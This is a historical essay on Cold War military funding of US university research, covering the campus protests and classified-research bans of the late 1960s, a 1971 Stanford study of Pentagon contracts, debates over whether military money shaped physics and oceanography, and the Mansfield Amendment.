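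The University of Pennsylvania had disbanded the institute by the time students picketed against it on 20 October 1966, according to the archive's note on Wingell's photograph *Vietnam War protest by students focusing on chemical war research at Penn* (1966). The two projects continued. In 1967 students occupied College Hall, the main administration building, for three days. It was the building's first sit-in, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette, the alumni magazine. The trustees then voted to end the university's connection with both projects.

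According to the encyclopedia, nearly two years of protest and debate led to the trustees' decision. It is less clear which objection persuaded them, because the faculty had condemned all secret research, while the trustees voted on two projects involving an especially unpopular kind of weapon.

The argument resumed in February 1969, this time over the University City Science Center, a nearby research park. NET Journal's television documentary *To Calm a Troubled Campus* described Penn as a major shareholder in the center, which had many defence contracts. Students held a six-day sit-in at College Hall. Among other things, they demanded that the center's charter prohibit all military or classified research and that the residents it had displaced receive help. The settlement, as described in Penn University Archives' *The 1969 College Hall Sit-In*, dealt almost entirely with housing and land.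 The trustees had also offered to endorse the faculty's condemnation of military research at the center, but Lyons (2003), in *The People of This Generation*, concludes that this sit-in, unlike the earlier struggle, produced more appearance of change than substance.

### Stanford bans classified research and sells its institute

In May 1966 Stanford admitted that its electronics laboratories had spent eight years on a study of electronic communications and surveillance for the Central Intelligence Agency. The laboratories also held classified contracts from the armed services. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, describes how two senior engineers, Frederick Terman and William Rambo, defended the work by arguing that academic freedom included the freedom to do classified research. Terman added that Harvard's ban on such research was partly for show, because its professors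 did secret work as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT. He said that some would call this hypocrisy and others expediency.

Rambo argued that the contracts were not very secret because virtually all the faculty and a third of the students held security clearances. This answered the complaint that researchers kept secrets from nearby colleagues, but scientists elsewhere still could not read or check the results. In 1967, a faculty committee nevertheless largely sided with the engineers. It found little evidence that security rules had harmed academic values and thought it paternalistic to keep students out of classified projects.

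The protesters' larger target was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation that the university had set up in 1946 to help local industry. Commercial clients brought in too little money, so SRI turned to the military, which by 1965 supplied about 64% of its revenue. Its projects included work on chemical weapons and on surveillance for fighting guerrillas in Thailand. In 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, and the university held $16.4 million.

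A joint committee of faculty and students disagreed about what to do with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Most members wanted Stanford to sell the institute to itself, on condition that it do no chemical weapons, counterinsurgency or other "morally offensive" research. Some thought such conditions were too vague to enforce and preferred to sell for the highest price and spend the money on something good. A radical minority opposed any sale because a separate SRI would continue the same research. They wanted Stanford to take control of the institute and redirect its research.

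On 9 April 1969 students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where most of the university's classified work took place. They stayed for nine days and used the laboratory's print shop to publish exposés of its research. The engineering dean, Joseph Pettit, announced that his school would accept no more classified contracts, hoping to prevent stricter rules. On 24 April the academic senate passed guidelines that in effect banned classified research from the campus. About $2 million in contracts no longer qualified. The faculty had rejected the case against secrecy two years earlier, and Leslie describes no new evidence about the effects of secrecy, so the occupation and the escalation of the war seem to have brought about the change.

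In May the trustees decided to sell SRI without restrictions. They argued that conditions would cripple a first-rate research organisation, and that merging it with the university would commit Stanford to more applied contract work than suited its purpose. Under the terms they presented in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its annual revenue, up to a total of $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue, reaching that total would have taken more than forty years.

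Stanford responded to the objection to secrecy with a rule that applied to every sponsor. It made no rule about the purpose of research, and it gave up its power to stop SRI from taking the contracts that had caused the protests.

### The March 4 movement at MIT

MIT had two large "special laboratories". Lincoln Laboratory, outside Boston, specialised in radar and missile defence and got 98% of its money from the Pentagon. The Instrumentation Laboratory, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper founded in 1932, developed inertial guidance, which lets a vehicle work out its position by measuring its own movements, without a compass or signals from the ground. Its systems guided the Apollo spacecraft and the Polaris submarine missile. By 1969 the laboratory was working on the Poseidon missile, which could send several nuclear warheads to separate targets. More than half the laboratory's budget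 came from the Pentagon, and everyone on its payroll, including students, needed a security clearance.

The MIT protest began at a dinner in the autumn of 1968, when some physics graduate students wondered what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the Vietnam War ended. Murray Eden, an MIT professor, tells the story in his introduction to Allen's *March 4* (1970), a collection of talks from the protest. The students settled for a one-day stoppage on 4 March 1969, a date that suited two eminent speakers. They wanted professors to lend the protest prestige, but many professors feared damaging MIT. The students worked through a Science Action Coordinating Committee, while faculty members founded the Union of Concerned Scientists. Jerome Wiesner, MIT's provost, doubted that one day off would achieve much. Eden conceded that stopping all basic research would embarrass the government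 but would not affect the industries that supplied the war.

Speakers drew enough people to fill a 1,200-seat auditorium for much of the day, but most laboratories worked much as usual, according to Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011). One speaker, Matthew Meselson, helped get Agent Orange restricted later that year.

The student committee wanted MIT to stop taking Pentagon research money and to convert the special laboratories to civilian work. The engineer Ronald Probstein described how his much smaller Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had already tried conversion. In 1966 it had $300,000 in Pentagon contracts for unclassified research relevant to missile re-entry and space exploration, but the staff felt their work had become unbalanced. They applied the same physics to smog, bladder infections and desalination. By 1969 the laboratory's outside funding had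 doubled and the military share was 35%. If the original $300,000 was all its outside money, it had kept about two thirds of its military income and added a good deal of civilian work. Probstein's colleagues could do this because their knowledge was general. A laboratory of about 1,900 people that specialised in guidance systems would have found it much harder.

### What the defenders said

After more protests, MIT appointed a review panel in late April under William Pounds, dean of its management school, and temporarily banned classified research. The panel included laboratory staff, students and the linguist Noam Chomsky, a prominent critic of the war. Its hearings covered much more than the academic freedom argument Terman and Rambo had made.

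Many defenders appealed to national need. William McMillan, a chemist who had been science adviser to the US commander in Vietnam, had told the March 4 audience that academics could help to shorten the war and reduce casualties, for example by finding better ways to detect mines. He asked whether critics wanted to give up the ability to defend the country. Most critics allowed exceptions. Harvard's policy made one for all-out war, and the Federation of American Scientists, which opposed both secret research and weapons contracts at universities, made one for national emergencies. The main disagreement was over what counted as an emergency. Wiesner had argued in 1967 that key periods of the Cold War counted, an argument that could justify secret research for decades.

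Lincoln Laboratory's staff argued that a university laboratory gave the government more honest advice than a company would. They said their analysis had convinced officials that Sentinel, a planned missile defence system, would not be effective. An outside critic without access to the classified data could not easily have done this. But Lincoln's director, Milton Clauser, admitted that the laboratory had also sent a radar unit to Vietnam to detect people approaching a US camp, after a personal appeal from John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief.

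Thomas Casey, who worked at the Instrumentation Laboratory, rejected the idea that weapons designers had a special moral responsibility. He thought that someone who designs missile guidance is no better qualified to decide how the country uses missiles than someone who designs televisions, and that an engineer who refused to build a missile the government considered necessary would be trying to dictate policy. His argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks scientists should have the final say on defence, but it doesn't show that a scientist or a university has a duty to take the contract. Chomsky pointed out that the laboratory's staff were not neutral either, because they needed a clearance to work there and so had to accept the government's decisions about national security.

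Jobs were also at stake, and a union representing 860 laboratory employees threatened to go to court if MIT cut its support for the research. Bridger counts 173 letters to the panel in favour of the laboratories or the status quo and 25 against weapons research, as well as petitions on both sides.

In June 1969 the panel called for more non-defence research at the laboratories. MIT separated from the Instrumentation Laboratory, which became the independent Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in 1973, but kept Lincoln. A ban on secrecy would have affected both, since 40% of Lincoln's research was classified, according to MIT's fact sheet. The outcome is closer to a distinction Wiesner drew for the panel than to such a ban. He thought MIT could study the technology behind weapons but should try not to develop "things that kill people". Lincoln's work did not fit this distinction neatly, because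 the laboratory also worked on decoys and jammers to get American missiles through Soviet defences.

### Where the work went

Much of the work continued nearby. When Stanford's Systems Techniques Laboratory closed in 1969, 25 of its staff moved to SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts with them, and six others started their own businesses. Draper's laboratory went on designing guidance for the Navy's submarine missiles. Bridger finds that failing to convert weapons laboratories, and removing them from elite campuses, contributed to the growth of defence research at less prestigious universities and private firms.

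The Pentagon did not fight the protesters very hard. In July 1969 Foster advised senators to let colleges solve their own problems and said punitive federal action would probably not help, according to the news report *Defense Department Urges College Solutions* (1969). He may have been relaxed because he could place the contracts elsewhere.

Defenders of the MIT laboratory also told the panel that if MIT stopped work on multiple warheads, Raytheon and General Electric would continue it at a higher cost. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had advised President Eisenhower and had since resigned from his Pentagon posts over Vietnam, thought that breaking up the laboratory would not halt the arms race and would probably just make Poseidon's guidance somewhat worse. But the laboratory's deputy director, Roger Woodbury, estimated that without its inventions industry might have taken another twenty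 years to reach the same point in inertial guidance. If Woodbury was right, a university that refuses early enough can delay a weapon considerably. By 1969 it was too late to do that with Poseidon, because engineers had already solved the hard problems and companies knew how to build the parts. MIT also kept the experts together under a new employer.

The bans made more difference on campus. After 1969 a Stanford engineering student no longer needed a security clearance to have access to all of the department's research, and the university no longer had to keep the Pentagon's secrets. These are gains for anyone who shares Spiro's view of what a university is for, but they do much less for someone whose concern was the people of Vietnam or Thailand. A ban on classified contracts also leaves professors free to do secret work as private consultants, as Terman said of Harvard, and it doesn't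 affect unclassified military research.

Separation even reduced the critics' ability to question weapons research. While MIT owned the Instrumentation Laboratory, its managers had to explain Poseidon to a panel that included Chomsky and a student activist. Once the laboratory was independent, no faculty or student body had the standing to ask for such an explanation. Stanford's radical minority had seen this problem when it argued against selling SRI.

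Many other universities kept their military laboratories or opened new ones. The Pentagon can give work to university-affiliated research centers without competition. *You Work for Us Now* (Reilly, 2025) finds that the 16 universities running these centers received 37% of the Pentagon's university research awards in 2008 and 59% in 2020. Other federal agencies' spending on university research did not become more concentrated in this way. Reilly argues that the Pentagon was buying more projects, such as aircraft research, that it wanted to steer closely and protect from leaks, which is easier at a single long-term center.

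The figures show that the Pentagon has easily found universities willing to work on its terms, and that a university that refuses those terms is now excluded from a larger share of the money. They cannot show that the bans caused the concentration, because they cover all Pentagon awards to those 16 universities, including grants for open research, and start almost forty years after Stanford's ban.

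### The same argument in Hawaii

The University of Hawaii had this debate in 2004 and 2005, when the Navy offered it a research center worth up to $50 million over five years. The university received $54 million from the Pentagon in the 2004–05 fiscal year. The plan met the objection to secret laboratories on campus by putting classified work on military sites and unclassified work on the university's Manoa campus. Manoa's Faculty Senate still voted against letting the Navy withhold scholarly findings from publication.

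Beverly Deepe Keever's article in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin also describes faculty concerns about the unclassified work. The Navy and other Pentagon sponsors would issue "task orders", and researchers would choose which to accept. Supporters liked this because nobody would have to write grant proposals, while opponents feared it would leave little room for the faculty's own ideas. Researchers who learned privileged information at the center would also face limits on outside work in the same field for three years after leaving, even if the information was not classified.

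The center opened in 2008. Its opponents had cited the Agent Orange tests on Kauai as a warning, but those tests were not secret, so a ban on classified research would not have stopped them.

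## Two descriptions of the same research at Stanford, 1971

Stanford's 1969 guidelines kept classified research off the campus, but the Pentagon went on paying for unclassified work there. On 9 February 1971 the faculty held 96 Pentagon research contracts worth $12.6 million and 15 development contracts worth $1.5 million. A group that included Stanton Glantz and Norm Albers studied all of them, hoping to settle an argument left over from the protests. Opponents had said that scientists had a moral duty to refuse military work during the war in Indochina. Supporters had replied that the Pentagon chose projects purely on scientific merit and was only funding the scientists' search for truth.

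The group belonged to the Stanford Workshops on Political and Social Issues, a programme of courses that students had started, and it published its results in two volumes. *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, 1974) later summarised the results in the journal *Science*.

### How the group compared the descriptions

Each project usually had two descriptions on file. The researcher's was at Stanford, and one by the official who monitored the contract was at the Defense Documentation Center, a Pentagon records office. The first volume printed the two together, with comments from faculty members who chose to add them. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) gives an example from laser research. The Stanford description was "High power broadly tunable laser action in the ultraviolet spectrum", while the Pentagon's included "Weaponry-lasers for increased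 damage effectiveness".

Such a contrast proves little by itself, because an official could attach a military purpose to a project that the Pentagon had chosen for other reasons. The group therefore also investigated how the services chose projects. They interviewed Pentagon officials, read the record of congressional hearings, and used code numbers in the Pentagon's files to match contracts with the services' published research objectives. They matched all but six contracts. The matches for Army contracts were less certain, because the Army's booklet of 51 "military themes" had no project numbers and the group had to make "educated guesses".

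### From a soldier's radio to a research contract

According to Glantz and Albers, each service went through four steps to turn a military need into a research objective:

1. It studied how well its forces carried out a task, such as whether a foot soldier could communicate with a commander. This produced an operational objective.
2. A military laboratory or systems division translated that into a systems objective, such as a new piece of communications equipment.
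3. The systems command worked out technical objectives, such as integrated circuits that use very little power.
4. The research office compared these with existing technology and the resources available, and drew up research objectives to fill the gaps.

Stanford had a contract called "Micropower Integrated Circuits", in which the investigator agreed to follow technical guidelines for circuits in portable equipment.

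Few academics saw the earlier steps, and most sent in unsolicited proposals. Officials sometimes suggested projects, but the group found no "arm-twisting" of people who weren't interested. The services didn't need to pressure anyone, because they received four to ten times as many proposals as they could fund.

The Pentagon required a proposal to pass two simultaneous reviews. Referees chosen by the National Academy of Sciences and its research council judged its scientific merit, and scientists in a military laboratory judged whether the research would help with the systems they were working on. Glantz and Albers write in their summary that the Pentagon considered merit only after it had found a military need, which doesn't fit their own account of the timing. The order makes little difference, though, if a proposal has to pass both reviews.

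### Night vision and a very cold refrigerator

William Spicer, a Stanford researcher with an Army contract, studied amorphous semiconductors, whose atoms lack the regular arrangement of a crystal. He shone light on them and measured the electrons that came off. The Army linked this work to photocathodes, the surfaces in night-vision devices that release electrons when light hits them, and described the project as a study of how disorder in a material affects its ability to release electrons. Spicer objected that "absolutely no connection can be made" between his studies and night vision.

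Robert Mace, who monitored the contract, said the Army's description was stilted but accurate. John Dawson, the chief scientist of the Army Research Office, understood why Spicer didn't recognise his work in it, but thought he was wrong to deny any connection. "Basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder," Dawson said. The Army treated the project as part of its night-vision programme. Spicer's paper on it appeared in the proceedings of an Army conference on night vision, where the director of the Night Vision Laboratory hoped academics would "tailor research" to assist the laboratory.

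Spicer later argued on more technical grounds that his results were unlikely to apply to the photocathodes then in use, which were very different from the germanium he studied. Newer ones, made of materials such as gallium arsenide, would, he said, become useless long before they were as disordered as his samples. He now called a contribution to night vision very doubtful, though he couldn't rule it out, and no more likely than one from research funded by a civilian agency. If he was right, the Army had a poor idea of what it would get for its money, but it could still have funded the project for the reason it gave, night vision.

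The Navy's support for Stanford's superconducting accelerator shows another way for both descriptions to be true. The machine produced a beam of electrons for physics experiments, most of which had no apparent military use. The Navy was interested in how the machine worked. Accelerating the beam takes a lot of microwave energy, and less of it is wasted if liquid helium cools the components until they become superconducting, or lose their electrical resistance. Robert Frosch, the Navy's assistant secretary for research and development, told senators that large-scale refrigeration of this kind could greatly improve some radar and electronic warfare systems, and would probably become practical on ships. Frosch was defending a budget, so he had good reason to find military uses for the research it funded. But the use he described was specific, and a physicist who worked only on the electron experiments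 might never have thought of it.

The development contracts were closer to finished equipment. The Navy and the Air Force paid Stanford engineers to work on devices that delay a signal by sending it along a surface as a sound wave. According to a trade journal, an aircraft can use such a device to hold a hostile radar pulse for a moment before sending it back, so that the radar operator thinks the aircraft is farther away. The journal said that components developed at Stanford could reduce signal loss during the delay.

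### Sound results and a biased selection

Glantz and Albers concluded that scientists carried out each project objectively, but that the availability of money biased their choice of projects. People often conflate complaints about how research is done with complaints about which research is chosen.

A finding is biased if the sponsor's interests affect the answer, for example when a company designs a drug trial to make its product look good. Other scientists may discover this by repeating the trial. Selection is biased if the sponsor's interests affect which questions scientists ask. The answers can all be correct, so repeating the experiments won't reveal this bias. One would have to look at the proposals that the sponsor turned down and, if possible, the ideas that scientists never proposed.

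The Stanford group studied only successful proposals, so it could show that military relevance was a condition of funding, but not how many good projects failed because of it. It also could not directly observe scientists changing their plans to suit the Pentagon. Its best evidence of a wider effect came from three Pentagon officials, who told the group in August 1971 that their department played "a powerful role in shaping the profile of engineering research". They said that laser physics at Stanford would get less support without the Pentagon, and that the National Science Foundation would probably spend the money on different types of project. They even thought that military interest had changed which areas of theoretical statistics developed. The officials may have exaggerated their influence because they had to justify their spending to Congress, but their statements are still surprising,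 since their defenders said that they funded science on merit alone.

The officials also thought that the Pentagon got more useful results by funding research directly than by leaving it to civilian agencies. In support, Glantz and Albers cite Project Hindsight, a Pentagon study from 1966. Its researchers traced the recent scientific and technical advances that had improved each component of weapons systems, and found that very few came from outside the defence sector. The Pentagon was assessing its own spending, and by counting only recent advances it left out older civilian science on which the weapons also depended. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that the sponsor makes no difference.

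### The Pentagon's reply

Washington newspapers reported on the first volume in August 1971, and the Pentagon responded in a position paper the following month. It accepted that the descriptions differed, but said researchers generally left out the military relevance of their work because the brochures it sent to universities didn't ask for it. Pentagon staff included it because they used their own descriptions to screen projects for relevance. The Pentagon also saw "some truth" in the suggestion that the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law requiring military relevance, had provoked the differences.

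This is a good defence of the professors, because leaving military uses off a form that doesn't ask about them isn't hiding anything. It is a much weaker defence of the Pentagon's claim to fund science on merit, because it confirms that officials screened projects for relevance.

The reply would damage the study more if officials had made up military purposes to satisfy the new law. Mace said that they wrote the descriptions because of pressure from Congress, but that the descriptions recorded principles the Army had always used. He could hardly have told the researchers anything else, since the law now required military relevance. The dates are better evidence that the purposes were not made up, because most of the contracts began before the law and the Army had already held a night-vision meeting in 1968.

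The Pentagon could have removed the discrepancy by asking academics to state the military uses of their research. Edward Reilley, one of the three officials, told Science in 1972 that this would "advertise" military weaknesses and that academics couldn't be expected to know what the Pentagon needed. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, worried about losing top scientists, which suggests that some would have refused the money if they had been asked to write down what it was for. They were free to decline a contract, but it was hard for them to object to a military purpose that nobody had mentioned to them.

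The reaction at Stanford was angrier, according to Primack and von Hippel. A representative of the university's research office visited a leading Pentagon official to say how much Stanford regretted the report. The official replied that he thought it was quite balanced, and that one of its authors was his daughter. Some faculty members, especially engineers, pressed the university to restrict the workshops. The university demanded stricter review of their publications, refused to pay for them and barred the programme from seeking outside money for them. The number of new reports then fell sharply. Primack had helped to found the workshops, so he wasn't a neutral observer. But by this account, the university did more than the Pentagon to discourage publication.

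### Was Stanford typical?

The group studied one university on one day, so the results can't show what the Pentagon had done in the 1950s. They also can't show how it treated other subjects, because Stanford was unusually strong in electronics, a field with obvious military uses. Much of the evidence linking research to particular weapons was classified, so the group could rarely trace a contract all the way to a military operation.

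The website Science and Revolution, which reproduces the 1974 article, contrasts it with comments that Noam Chomsky made in 2016. Chomsky, who had sat on MIT's review panel in 1969, said that "the military didn't care what you were doing". In his view, taxpayers paid, through the Pentagon, to develop high-tech industry, and private companies eventually took the profits. The Stanford evidence contradicts his claim that the military didn't care, at least for the contracts of 1971. His claim about industry could still be true, because the Pentagon could choose projects for military reasons and also benefit industry.

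Gravity physics is a better counterexample. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (Peebles, 2016) describes how military agencies supported speculative experiments that scientists did out of curiosity. Irwin Shapiro, who used radar to test Einstein's general theory of relativity, recalled that the military never tried to guide this research. Peebles suggests that officials thought such work was cheap and harmless, might eventually prove useful, and kept them in touch with experts whose advice they might need. These reasons are looser than those the Stanford group found. But historians have also linked Shapiro's planetary radar to the military's efforts to detect incoming Soviet missiles. The Pentagon didn't need to steer his experiments if it was already interested in powerful radar, just as the Navy could learn about refrigeration without directing the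 electron experiments.

### Did military money change American physics?

Historians have argued about the same problem on a larger scale. In 1987 Paul Forman wrote about the funding of American physics between 1940 and 1960, and Kaiser (2020) summarises his figures in a lecture at MIT. Money for basic physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96% of it in 1949 and 98% in 1954, although Congress had created the National Science Foundation in between.

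Forman argued that this patronage had changed the character of physics as well as its size, by drawing physicists away from fundamental problems and towards devices. Historians call this the distortion thesis. The history of lasers offers some support for it. Physics Today's *Cold War science* describes Benjamin Wilson's argument that nonlinear optics, a field of laser physics, grew out of the idea of shooting down missiles with lasers. The field's founders combined secret research for defence contractors with open research at elite universities.

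Daniel Kevles took a more favourable view. In *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), he agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, and that physics became part of a national security network. But he found that physics flourished and became more diverse. Physicists studied the particles that make up matter as well as electronics, which the armed forces plainly needed.

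The two historians' evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do. Forman's percentages include the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons. It also paid for most of the big particle accelerators, so some of Forman's "defence" money bought the fundamental physics that Kevles had in mind. We can't tell from the funding figures what physicists would have done with less military money. They might have spent a larger share of their time on fundamental problems, but they might also have had far less time and equipment.

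In *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, Bromberg (2006) examined the papers of scientists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, two fields that supporters of the distortion thesis had used as prime examples. She found that scientists working on military devices were also pursuing fundamental questions. This counts against the idea that devices simply pushed fundamental physics aside, although those questions may still have arisen from the device work.

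Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, conclude from a wider range of studies that patrons did not determine the outcomes of research. One of their examples is a military-funded project in which researchers interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This is good evidence that military money need not bias findings, but it doesn't show that the choice of topics was unbiased, because the military had still decided that Soviet society was worth studying.

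Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, thinks Forman had a point but that historians who "follow the money" miss a good deal because they concentrate on subjects that interested the military. In her view, they also can't explain why officials believed pure science would help win the Cold War. She objects to dividing research into clean and dirty according to its sponsor, since civilian projects served American prestige and power too.

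### What the Navy left out of oceanography

Oceanography makes it easier to see what a sponsor leaves out, because the field had one dominant patron for several decades. In *Science on a Mission*, Oreskes (2020) traces the field's relationship with the US Navy from before the Second World War to the end of the century. American oceanographers had mostly done small projects in shallow coastal water until the Navy began paying them to study the deep ocean, because it needed to hide its own submarines and find other countries'.

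Navy funding produced a great deal of good science. Sonar operators had trouble with the thermocline, a layer in which the water temperature changes quickly with depth, so the Navy paid oceanographers to investigate. According to Watkins and Ohnesorge's (2023) review of her book, Oreskes connects this work with an influential model of how deep water circulates. This was also biased selection, but science gained from it because the military problem drew attention to something that almost everyone else had ignored.

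Secrecy did more obvious damage. Oreskes argues that the Navy's restrictions on sea floor data delayed acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, because scientists couldn't discuss the evidence openly. Some mapmakers got around the rules by publishing classified maps with the details blurred.

Oreskes's history of the submersible Alvin is directly relevant to the two descriptions at Stanford. She shows that the Navy wanted Alvin for tasks such as salvaging sunken submarines, and that Alvin spent its first three years on military missions. In the popular version, scientists wanted it to look for hot springs on the ocean floor, where they later found communities of animals living without sunlight. Oceanographers used to joke that they painted their projects blue, meaning that they pretended their research had military value to get Navy money.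 Oreskes thinks they more often painted them white afterwards, by playing down a real military purpose. She suggests that some wanted to seem trustworthy and some were deceiving themselves.

If she is right, researchers' own accounts of military influence deserve some suspicion, including Spicer's objection and Shapiro's memories. Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that this is a problem for philosophers who want scientists to be open about the values behind their work, because scientists may not describe those values reliably.

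In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin to study giant deep-sea animals, but such research was a low priority for the Navy, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. Oreskes finds the neglect of marine biology especially striking because it also discouraged research on whether the Navy's own technology harmed animals.

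The gap became a practical problem when the Cold War ended and oceanographers looked for new sponsors. They proposed to measure ocean warming by sending loud pulses of sound through the water and timing their arrival, since temperature affects the speed of sound. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm marine mammals. The objection surprised the oceanographers, who had little evidence to answer it, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. They had spent decades studying how sound travels through the sea but had received almost no funding to study how it affects marine animals.

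Oreskes also argues that the Navy's priorities made most oceanographers late to appreciate climate change. This is harder to establish, because without the Navy they might have turned to the climate sooner or remained a small group working near the shore, with few measurements of the deep ocean to study.

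## The Mansfield Amendment and the loss of military money in the 1970s

In the early 1970s the Pentagon withdrew much of its money from American universities. Economists have used that withdrawal to estimate the effects of military funding, since nobody can observe what physicists or oceanographers would have studied without it during the Cold War. The Mansfield Amendment, a single sentence of law, had a much smaller direct effect than its reputation suggests, although writers on several fields of science blame it for the losses.

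### What Mansfield wanted

The amendment became law on 19 November 1969 as section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, which authorised the Pentagon's research and procurement for the 1970 fiscal year. It barred the Pentagon from spending that money on any research project that lacked "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, wanted civilian agencies to pay for civilian science and the Pentagon to pay only for research it needed. *William A. Bardeen* (2026), a biography of a physicist who was a young academic at the time, gives another aim, to make non-military funding available to universities during the protests over Vietnam.

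The student protesters at MIT had wanted universities to give up weapons research but keep their other research. Mansfield's rule ended Pentagon funding for that other research while allowing the Pentagon to keep paying for weapons work. Both aims could have been met if civilian agencies had taken over the research the Pentagon dropped, but section 203 gave them no money to do so.

### How the Pentagon reviewed its projects

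On 2 December 1969 the deputy secretary of defence ordered the manager of every research project to state in writing what the research was, what it was for and which military function it served. The services were to end any project that failed the test. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, to check the results, and it reported to him in June 1970 in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*.

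GAO found that nobody had defined "direct and apparent" or "specific military function". The Pentagon's research chief told the services that clear criteria did not yet exist. One of his officials later told the auditors that there should not be any, because the decision was a matter of individual judgement. The services and agencies then reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects, with these results:

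| Agency | Projects reviewed | Disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |

Reviewers in the same service often disagreed. Six Navy officials looked at each project in turn, and each could overrule the one before. The scientists who ran the programmes rejected five of 200 general physics projects, but by the end the Navy had rejected 47. The Chief of Naval Research said he had rejected physics he considered several steps removed from naval needs. In the Air Force, reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a senior official restored 73 of them because he thought the reviewers, who were not astronomers, had missed possible uses in communications and surveillance.

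The services usually said they were dropping a project because a civilian agency was responsible for the problem or because the research was too far from any application. The Air Force ended 26 of its 27 projects in nuclear physics, on which it had spent about $12 million. It also stopped paying for a study of migrating swans, which it had hoped would help prevent collisions with aircraft. The Navy gave up research on diet and tooth decay after 14 years, saying that most sailors didn't serve long enough.

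Some of the Army's mathematics projects seem to be exceptions to the 1971 Stanford study's conclusion that a proposal had to pass a test of military relevance. The Army had supported research on Riemann spaces, a topic in pure mathematics, for 15 years at a cost of about $343,000. GAO found that it had done so mainly because of the mathematician's reputation, and saw no sign that anyone had considered the Army's needs in any of the eight renewals. A senior Pentagon official also told the auditors that top managers had first looked at the research in detail in the 1970 reviews. GAO chose these examples from the projects that failed, so they don't show how common such grants were. But the Pentagon had evidently funded some science on merit alone, as its defenders said, until the amendment ended the practice.

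The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million of the 1970 budget, about 2% of the $379 million available for basic research. The immediate savings were smaller, because the services had already committed $6.6 million of the $8.8 million or were spending it in their own laboratories. They cancelled plans to spend the other $2.2 million. The longer-term loss was larger, since many of the projects had run for a decade or more and would probably have continued. The Air Force had given 72 of its rejected projects nearly $19 million in earlier years.

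### How a limit on military influence multiplied military purposes

Every project that survived now needed a written military purpose, including those whose sponsors had never asked for one. The Navy's review form had a category for projects whose title or stated objective broke the rule but "could be revised to meet the requirement". The Army's research office in Durham, North Carolina, decided that almost all of its statements needed clarifying and told its scientific divisions to rewrite them. Officials admitted to GAO that nearly any project could seem relevant "by use of the proper phrases".

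ARPA had given two universities about $4.1 million to develop computer methods for behavioural scientists, and planned to give them another $5.5 million. The university described the work as developing general tools for organising data, running statistics and testing theories. In its statement, ARPA proposed using the tools to work out why a few fighter pilots in the Korean War had shot down many enemy aircraft while others had shot down none, to track spare parts, and to plan airdrops of safe-conduct passes. GAO thought the project seemed better suited to the National Science Foundation, which had a legal duty to develop computer methods for research.

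ARPA's examples may have been honest, because a good general method for analysing data can be used for all those things. Military relevance is therefore a poor test for excluding civilian science, since the more general a piece of research is, the easier it is to think of a military use for it.

The pressure to state a purpose began before the amendment. In *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007), Gilford, a statistician who had managed research funding for the Navy, recalled a congressman saying that "the honeymoon with basic research is over". She decided not to recommend any project without a statement of its relevance to the Navy. Her interviewer connected this with the Mansfield Amendment but dated the amendment to 1968, the year before Congress passed it. ARPA's director said he had been steering the agency's projects towards defence since late 1967, so for him the new law mainly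 added a written record.

Mansfield's rule could make research more military in two ways. Officials who had to justify each grant might choose different grants, or they might choose as before and drop only the projects that were hardest to justify. In the second case, the remaining research would be more military on average even if nobody changed an experiment. GAO's figures clearly show that some projects were dropped this way, but they can't show how many scientists redesigned their next proposal.

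Accounts of individual fields attribute larger effects to the law. According to *A Golden Age of General Relativity?* (2016), the amendment ended the Air Force's support for research on gravitation, which had begun in 1956. This is consistent with the Air Force's move away from physics in the 1970 review. The essay *Man and Machine* (2013) argues that the law pushed ARPA away from open-ended research on artificial intelligence and towards projects with a defined mission. ARPA dropped nothing in its review, so any such effect must have come later, when the agency chose new projects.

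### Congress softens the rule

Section 203 applied only to money authorised by that year's act. In 1970 Congress replaced it with a weaker rule. A project now needed only to have, in the opinion of the secretary of defence, "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". Congress put this wording into permanent law in 1988 (U.S. Code, 2011). A later version in the Code lets the Pentagon fund any research that the secretary considers "of potential interest" to the department.

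These changes removed most of the rule's force. The Army's Durham office had taken "apparent" to mean that officials must be able to explain the military connection to a layman. An outsider could challenge that explanation much more easily than a secretary's opinion that the research might one day be of military interest. The practice of stating a military purpose still survived, as the MURI awards of 2026 show.

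### Why the money fell so far

*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that Pentagon funding of university research fell by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. It attributes the fall to political pressures. A review disqualified projects worth 2% of the research budget, which is too little to explain the fall by itself, but it may also have discouraged officials from starting new projects and academics from proposing them.

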